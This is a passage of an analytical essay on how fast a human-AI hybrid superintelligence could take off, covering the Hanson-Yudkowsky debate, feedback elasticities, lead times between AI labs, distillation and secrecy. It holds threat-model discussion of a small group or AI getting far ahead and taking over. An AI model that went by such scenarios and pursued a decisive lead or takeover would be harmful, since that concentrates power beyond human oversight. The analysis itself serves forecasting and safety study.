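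Christiano's argument suits a hybrid better than an independent AI. Yudkowsky is right that a nearly finished machine can be useless, but in a hybrid, people can do whatever the software can't do yet. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an example from driving. A self-driving car has to be good enough at every part of driving before anyone lets it on the road, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore jump when such cars arrived, but navigation would not, because human drivers already use computers for it.

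Copying software quickly does not by itself cause a jump either. AI Impacts compares advanced AI with a new audio player, which could reach millions of machines almost at once but would replace players that were only slightly worse. By the same reasoning, if most researchers already used good AI tools, a hybrid's software would have to be much better than those tools to cause a jump, but its release could change a great deal at once if they had nothing like it.

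Yudkowsky also objects to judging a takeoff by world output. He expects regulation and institutional habits to keep output close to its trend until an AI can get around them, after which everything changes abruptly. A hybrid's effect on output could be delayed in a similar way. The twenty thousand researchers might improve steadily for ten years while licensing rules kept most of their discoveries out of use. A change in the rules could then release the backlog, making output jump without any jump in the group's ability.

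### When gains feed further gains

So far m has changed only through membership. In a real hybrid, members would also use their higher productivity to improve the software and methods that had made them productive. *Superintelligence 6*, another instalment of the online reading group, gives Bostrom's equation for growth of this kind:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

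Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought that organisations have high recalcitrance, because people put enormous effort into improving them, yet the world's productivity grows only about 2 per cent a year. He thought the internet's recalcitrance was perhaps moderate, but likely to rise as people used up the easiest improvements. A hybrid would combine software that engineers can improve quickly with an organisation that is much harder to change.

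Bostrom expected optimisation power to climb steeply after "crossover", the point at which a system's own work becomes the main cause of its improvement. The reading group's notes use Google to show how far a system can be from that point. If Google's employees spend 0.5 per cent of their time searching the web, a search engine that is 10 per cent faster saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives hardly any sooner. If a hybrid's members spent 80 per cent of their time working through the system, the same improvement would save them 8 per cent.

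Even strong feedback does not have to accelerate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the strength of feedback as an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the level already reached rises by 1 per cent. The same idea applies to m once everybody has joined:

dm/dt = c mᴱ

Here c sets the initial pace and E is the total elasticity. If E is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if E is above 1, it accelerates. Suppose m starts at 3 and is growing by 10 per cent a year:

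| E | m after 3 years | m after 10 years | m after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 13.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 48.0 |

After three years the cases are almost impossible to tell apart, so we could not tell from a hybrid's early record which course it was on. In the bottom row, the formula makes m infinite after 20 years, though in practice something would run out first. Even in that row, m never jumps. But AI Impacts concedes that if growth accelerated quickly enough, it would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

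To find E, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities around each feedback loop and add the results. Suppose 1 per cent better software makes members 0.5 per cent more productive, and members who are 1 per cent more productive improve the software 0.8 per cent faster. That loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If earlier progress also helps directly, with an elasticity of 0.3, E is 0.7 and growth slows.

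Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress in AI research would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in a broad index of AI ability made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the gain since coding agents appeared at about 9 per cent per point. This is some of the best evidence on feedback in hybrids of people and machines, because it comes from engineers who use AI in their work. The estimate is rough, because it relies on reports of how much AI helps those engineers, and it has been rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), a research organisation where two of the paper's authors work, does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

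*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other work makes growth explosive within six years. But people would no longer contribute to software research, so the hybrid would already have become an independent AI in the field that mattered most.

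### What people do to the feedback

While people are still needed, their time will probably be a bottleneck. In the previous section's formula, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. At the starting point, 1 per cent more AI output raises the result by 0.5 per cent. After AI output has doubled with no more human effort, another 1 per cent raises it by only about 0.11 per cent. If the software's effect on members in the example above weakened in the same way, the total elasticity would fall from 0.7 to about 0.39.

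New members bring more human effort and can restore the balance. A hybrid's feedback may therefore be strongest while it is still recruiting and weaken once nearly everyone has joined. Cunningham and colleagues name other possible bottlenecks, including data and the computing power needed for experiments, and think an acceleration could begin and then fade. The more sceptical *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction and repetition increase as developers add more agents and computing power, so progress will look more linear than exponential. METR does not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming.

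People also affect how fast feedback runs. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led to an average of k new ones. The physicists pulled out a control rod in small steps, and each time the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Then one more small pull brought k to 1.0006, and the number kept doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

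The doubling took two minutes only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reactor is a useful comparison here, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about AI. Results that have to wait for a person are like the late neutrons. A hybrid that needs those results to keep improving grows at a human pace, but if its software could keep improving without them, feedback of the same strength might run thousands of times faster.

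### People start from different places

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) give another reason to expect a long transition. They distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using technology and other means. Techne has improved enormously over history, while human intelligence has changed little. Techne also varies more from person to person, so they argue that machines would overtake people gradually.

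The more people vary in techne, the longer machines take to pass them all, but the transition can still be short if machines improve fast enough. Suppose machine techne grows by 50 per cent a year. If the most capable person has twice the techne of the least capable, machines take less than two years to go from matching the least capable to matching the most capable. If the most capable person has 100 times as much, they take more than eleven years. But if machine techne doubled every month, even the hundredfold range would take less than seven months.

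The argument fits a hybrid well at first. A surgeon with a modern laboratory and a village nurse with a phone would gain different amounts from joining, and at different times, so the average would rise smoothly. The argument may fit less well later, because shared software makes people more alike. At Procter & Gamble, AI removed much of the difference between researchers' proposals and those of commercial staff. Once most people depend on the same system, a change to it can affect them all at once.

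### What could still cause a jump

In the output model, a small change in membership or in the software changes output by

ΔY = (m − 1)Δa + aΔm

Ten years of growth at 3 per cent is a rise of about 34 per cent, so spread avoids a moderate discontinuity as long as output never rises by that much in a single step. With m at 3, this claim of no discontinuity holds under four conditions:

- People join gradually. For the claim to hold even in yearly data, r has to stay below about 1.1.
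- No single improvement raises members' productivity by more than about a third.
- The group is already useful when it is small, so it doesn't have to reach a critical size first.
- Feedback does not accelerate so sharply that output rises by a third between one measurement and the next.

They apply to world output, which could stay smooth while one small group pulled far ahead of everyone else.

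The joining condition could fail if a company that already had a billion users invited all of them on the same day. Even if they took nine months to learn to use the system fully, output would triple within a year, an increase that would ordinarily take 37 years. Output would double in under a year with no earlier four-year doubling, so this would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. Developers at one enthusiastic company roughly doubled their output nine months after they first used AI, so a nine-month learning time is not absurd. However, the company would need enough computing power for everyone at once, and few organisations could reorganise that quickly.

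Software updates are a stronger exception, because their effect grows as the system spreads. Once 90 per cent of people have joined, an update that lifts m from 3 to 4 raises output from 2.8 to 3.7 almost at once, a rise of 32 per cent, or a little over nine years of ordinary progress. With only 10 per cent joined, the same update would raise output from 1.2 to 1.3, which is less than three years' worth. If the update lifted m from 3 to 5 after 90 per cent had joined, the discontinuity would be about 17 years. The jump would come from the software, but it would reach nearly everyone on the same day because the system had already spread fast.

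AI Impacts notes that the number of people using a new version of an operating system shoots up on the day of its release, while the performance of operating systems in general hardly changes. The exception therefore requires an update that is far better than the previous version and that people can use without much practice. Twelve monthly updates that each raised m by about 0.08 would produce the same total gain with no noticeable jump. A bad update could cause a sudden drop. If it stopped the whole system, output would fall from 2.8 to 1, or lower if people had forgotten how to work without it.

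A threshold in network size could do the same with no change in the software. Suppose the shared records are too patchy to help members until 40 per cent of people have joined, at which point m goes straight to 3. Output then jumps from 1 to 1.8, which is about 20 years of progress. AI Impacts illustrates this kind of threshold with boats that improve steadily until one can reach the next island.

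It also gives a reason to doubt that such thresholds matter much in practice. If people can see a large reward for crossing a threshold, they will spend heavily to cross it, and the cost will offset much of the gain. For example, the founders of a hybrid could pay hospitals to share their records before sharing was worthwhile. Thresholds would also probably differ between fields. If a tenth of the gain came from cancer research, crossing the threshold in that field at 40 per cent membership would raise output by only 8 per cent.

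The largest jump might come from removing people. AI Impacts accepts that some of a machine's advantages, such as speed, are hard to share with a human partner. In the earlier example of a task that needs an hour of human judgement, leaving out the person made the work eleven times as fast once AI was 100 times faster than today's. That gain equals about 80 years of progress at 3 per cent a year. Competing companies would probably spread out the gain by removing people from one task at a time, as soon as doing so was worthwhile. But if a law kept people in every task for years while the AI became faster, repealing it could bring most of the gain at once.

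## Whether one group could get far ahead first

The output model in the previous section assumes that people in many organisations join over several years. A company or a state might instead keep a hybrid to itself and use it to get far ahead before outsiders could join.

### UberTool

The economist Robin Hanson examined a plan of this kind in 2008 blog posts that drew long replies from Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both sides. Hanson began by noting that people use tools to improve other tools, as when a chip-design program helps engineers make a faster chip, which then runs the program faster. When such loops are short and strong, a set of tools can improve very quickly. Hanson thought these bursts usually fade soon, and that no more than three in all of history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

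Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, that believes it has found an exceptionally good set of tools. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements secret and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It keeps doing this until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to think like investors and say what would convince them the plan had even a tiny chance.

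His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who had proposed using each gain in effectiveness to pursue the next. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco his team's working versions of a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, and he led a skilled group that spent years building tools to build better tools, though he never claimed that the team would take over the world. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

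In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson concluded that Engelbart's tools had not made his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that a few missing insights explained this, or that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should expect a small team of AIs to succeed.

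One laboratory running out of money is weak evidence, because it might have failed for reasons unrelated to its tools. Still, a team that had become many times as productive as its competitors would probably have found funding.

### Leaks, suppliers and trade

Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Three of his factors matter most here:

- Information leaks. The more competitors learn about the leader's methods, the more they can copy.
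- Firms depend on each other. A leader that buys its parts from other firms shares some of its gains with them.
- Competitors use common standards, so a leaked idea is easier to understand and to fit into their own products.

He thought farming and industry had produced less one-sided outcomes than the origin of life, mainly because information leaked more. In an earlier essay on self-sufficiency, he argued that people who write about the future underestimate how much everyone depends on everyone else. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade with the rest of the world also improve and remain far more capable.

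The twenty thousand researchers would depend on other companies for chips, electricity and laboratory supplies, and on hospitals for patients. Unless they worked for an AI company, they would probably rent their AI from one that also served their competitors.

### Tools that leave the brain alone

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a reason he thought would not apply to AI. Most thinking happens in brain processes that people cannot observe in themselves, and Engelbart's tools did not improve those processes. Cutting and pasting text helps a writer rearrange her sentences but does not help her think of better ones. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of her effort went into working around the typewriter's limits, an expected improvement of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent.

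The outside world was the other obstacle. Suppose a team's tools make it 50 per cent more productive, and reinvesting that gain adds another 10 per cent and then 1 per cent. In total the team becomes

1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67

times as productive. If a thousand times as many people are working on similar problems elsewhere, they still outproduce the team by about 600 to one. An AI could escape both limits, Yudkowsky argued, because it could rewrite the processes that do its thinking and take over more and more of the work that the team had relied on outsiders to do.

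Hanson was not convinced that this was a difference in kind. Many innovations have let people change something previously fixed, and he asked why only changes to the mind should count as self-reinforcing. He also thought that modern computers had raised office workers' productivity by much more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that gains matter only if they help people make still better tools. This distinction is fair, but it implies that a tool could matter without altering anyone's brain, if it helped enough with making other tools.

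A hybrid has features of both Engelbart's laboratory and Yudkowsky's AI. Its people's brains don't change, but its software can suggest hypotheses and arguments, which is part of the work that a word processor left to the writer. Engineers can also rewrite that software. How far a group can get ahead therefore depends on what share of the progress it uses comes from its own work. In Yudkowsky's example, a team creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, so becoming 50 per cent better at its work speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent. If a hybrid inside a leading AI company created 40 per cent of the progress it used, the same improvement would speed up that progress by 20 per cent.

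The twenty thousand researchers would be closer to the first figure if they worked in medicine and rented their software. Hanson's argument therefore applies to most hybrids, while Yudkowsky's applies best to one that builds its own AI. Such a hybrid could get further ahead by letting the software do more of the improving, but it would then be becoming an independent AI. Yudkowsky thought that a small group with brain-computer interfaces could take over the world even at human speed, provided that each gain in intelligence led to further gains fast enough. He suspected that Hanson would disagree.

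### What a lead is worth

If capability doubles every T months, a group that is L months ahead leads by a factor of

2^(L/T)

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.3 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 8 | 2 |
| 2 years | 64 | 4 |

A two-year lead could therefore be modest or overwhelming, depending on the pace of progress. Yudkowsky gave an extreme case in which simulated researchers run ten thousand times as fast as people. A state that got an improvement 50 minutes before its competitors would then have nearly a year of research time to use it.

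The meaning of the factor depends on what is doubling. If the output of a hybrid's AI is doubling but people are still a bottleneck, most of the advantage disappears. In the equal-weights formula used earlier for AI output and human effort, doubling AI output raises the result by 21 per cent, and multiplying it by 64 raises the result by only 26 per cent. A hybrid with a two-year lead in software would then be hardly more productive than one with a four-month lead, unless its AI could also take over work that had needed people.

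A lead can also grow. Suppose every group's capability doubles every four months, and a group that is four months ahead uses its advantage to start doubling every three. It is twice as capable as the others at first, four times as capable after a year and 64 times after five years. The gap grows steadily, so competitors have several years to copy what the leader is doing.

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure how far a follower is behind. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the leader's capability doubles every four months and the follower's every eight, a follower with half the leader's capability is four months behind by the first measure and eight months behind by the second.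 Most published figures use the first measure, so they can make catching up seem easier than it is.

### Leads among AI models

Nobody can measure how far one hybrid superintelligence is ahead of another, but there is good data on the AI models that a hybrid would use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long it takes for a capability to spread beyond its owner's control. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that from January to May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. This counts an open model as having caught up when its score is statistically hard to tell apart from the closed model's. If it has to score strictly higher, the average lag is six months.

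The average gap in scores was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The highest score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is worth

8/14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Other comparisons give similar lags. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open models' lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. With capability doubling every four months, a lag of four to seven months is a 2- to 3.4-fold difference in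 capability.

The leading model also changes quickly. GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models have led since, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none for as long as a hundred days. Some led by margins too small to be statistically significant. A company can also replace its own model at the top, as OpenAI did when o1 overtook o1-mini, and those two models led for a combined 194 days. Companies therefore hold the lead for longer than the median suggests, but still for far less than two years.

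SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, thinks the gap between laboratories widens and narrows in cycles. A leading laboratory makes an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. The firm concludes that "nothing stays secret forever." One way to catch up is distillation, or training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that somebody sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it works.

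### What companies hold back

These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, profit or competition, so the true gap may be larger. A company that used a model internally for six months before releasing it would be ten months ahead of an open model that matched it four months after release. With a four-month doubling time, a ten-month lead is a factor of about 5.7, compared with 2 for the four months since release.

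Companies also release some abilities only to chosen users. In September 2026, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. There is good reason for such limits. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. But this only works if some people have the abilities before everyone else, and a hybrid made up of those people would have a lead because of a safety policy.

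Cost keeps out other competitors. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the open model that was only six to seven months behind on cyber abilities in October. The leading companies' far higher spending seems to have bought them a fairly short lead, at least in the models they release.

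### Could a hybrid stay secret?

A hybrid would be harder to copy than a model. Competitors who obtained its software would still lack its records of failed experiments and its members' experience of when to trust each other and the AI. A large company could easily take years to build these. A competitor might therefore be four months behind in software but two years behind overall.

A hybrid's owner could protect this advantage by never selling access, since nobody can distil a system they cannot query. But the owner would then give up income from customers and the thousands of small improvements that Hanson thought tools get from a large community of users.

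Secrecy is also difficult with so many members. If each of n people independently has a probability q of revealing the method in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for t years is

(1 − q)^(nt)

Suppose each member has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the secret in any given year. A team of 200 would then have a 96 per cent chance of keeping it for two years, but a group of 20,000 would have only about a 2 per cent chance. A single leak might reveal little, since no member understands all of the work. The group could limit the damage further by telling members only what they needed to know, but that would cut many of the links that make it more than 20,000 separate hybrids.

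Members also have lives and careers outside the group. Scientists want to publish, and competitors can hire them. If one company suddenly produced a run of new drugs, everyone else would realize that it had found something worth copying.

States can keep secrets better than companies because they can prosecute leakers and fund work that earns nothing. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood what was at stake would leave such a powerful technology in a private company's hands. Shulman was discussing simulated human brains, but the same reasoning could apply to a human-machine hybrid. Hanson accepted that a group which saw itself in a total war might keep a breakthrough to itself and turn it into military power. He warned that such wars are self-fulfilling, because once a substantial group believes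 it is in one, others have to act as if they are too. In peacetime, he thought, firms would do better to trade and become dependent on each other.

A company may not need secrecy to stay in control. It could let a billion people join through its own servers, where each would see only their own part of the work. If a hybrid became more useful as it grew, its size would also protect it from competitors. In the earlier example where productivity rises with membership, a system that 40 per cent of people had joined would make its members 80 per cent more productive, while one that 10 per cent had joined would make its members only 20 per cent more productive. People would have good reason to choose the larger system, even if the smaller had better software. Common standards that let members take their records with them would make it easier to leave. Without such standards, output could rise as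 smoothly as the model predicts while one company decided who could join, what the software did and which members got its strongest abilities.
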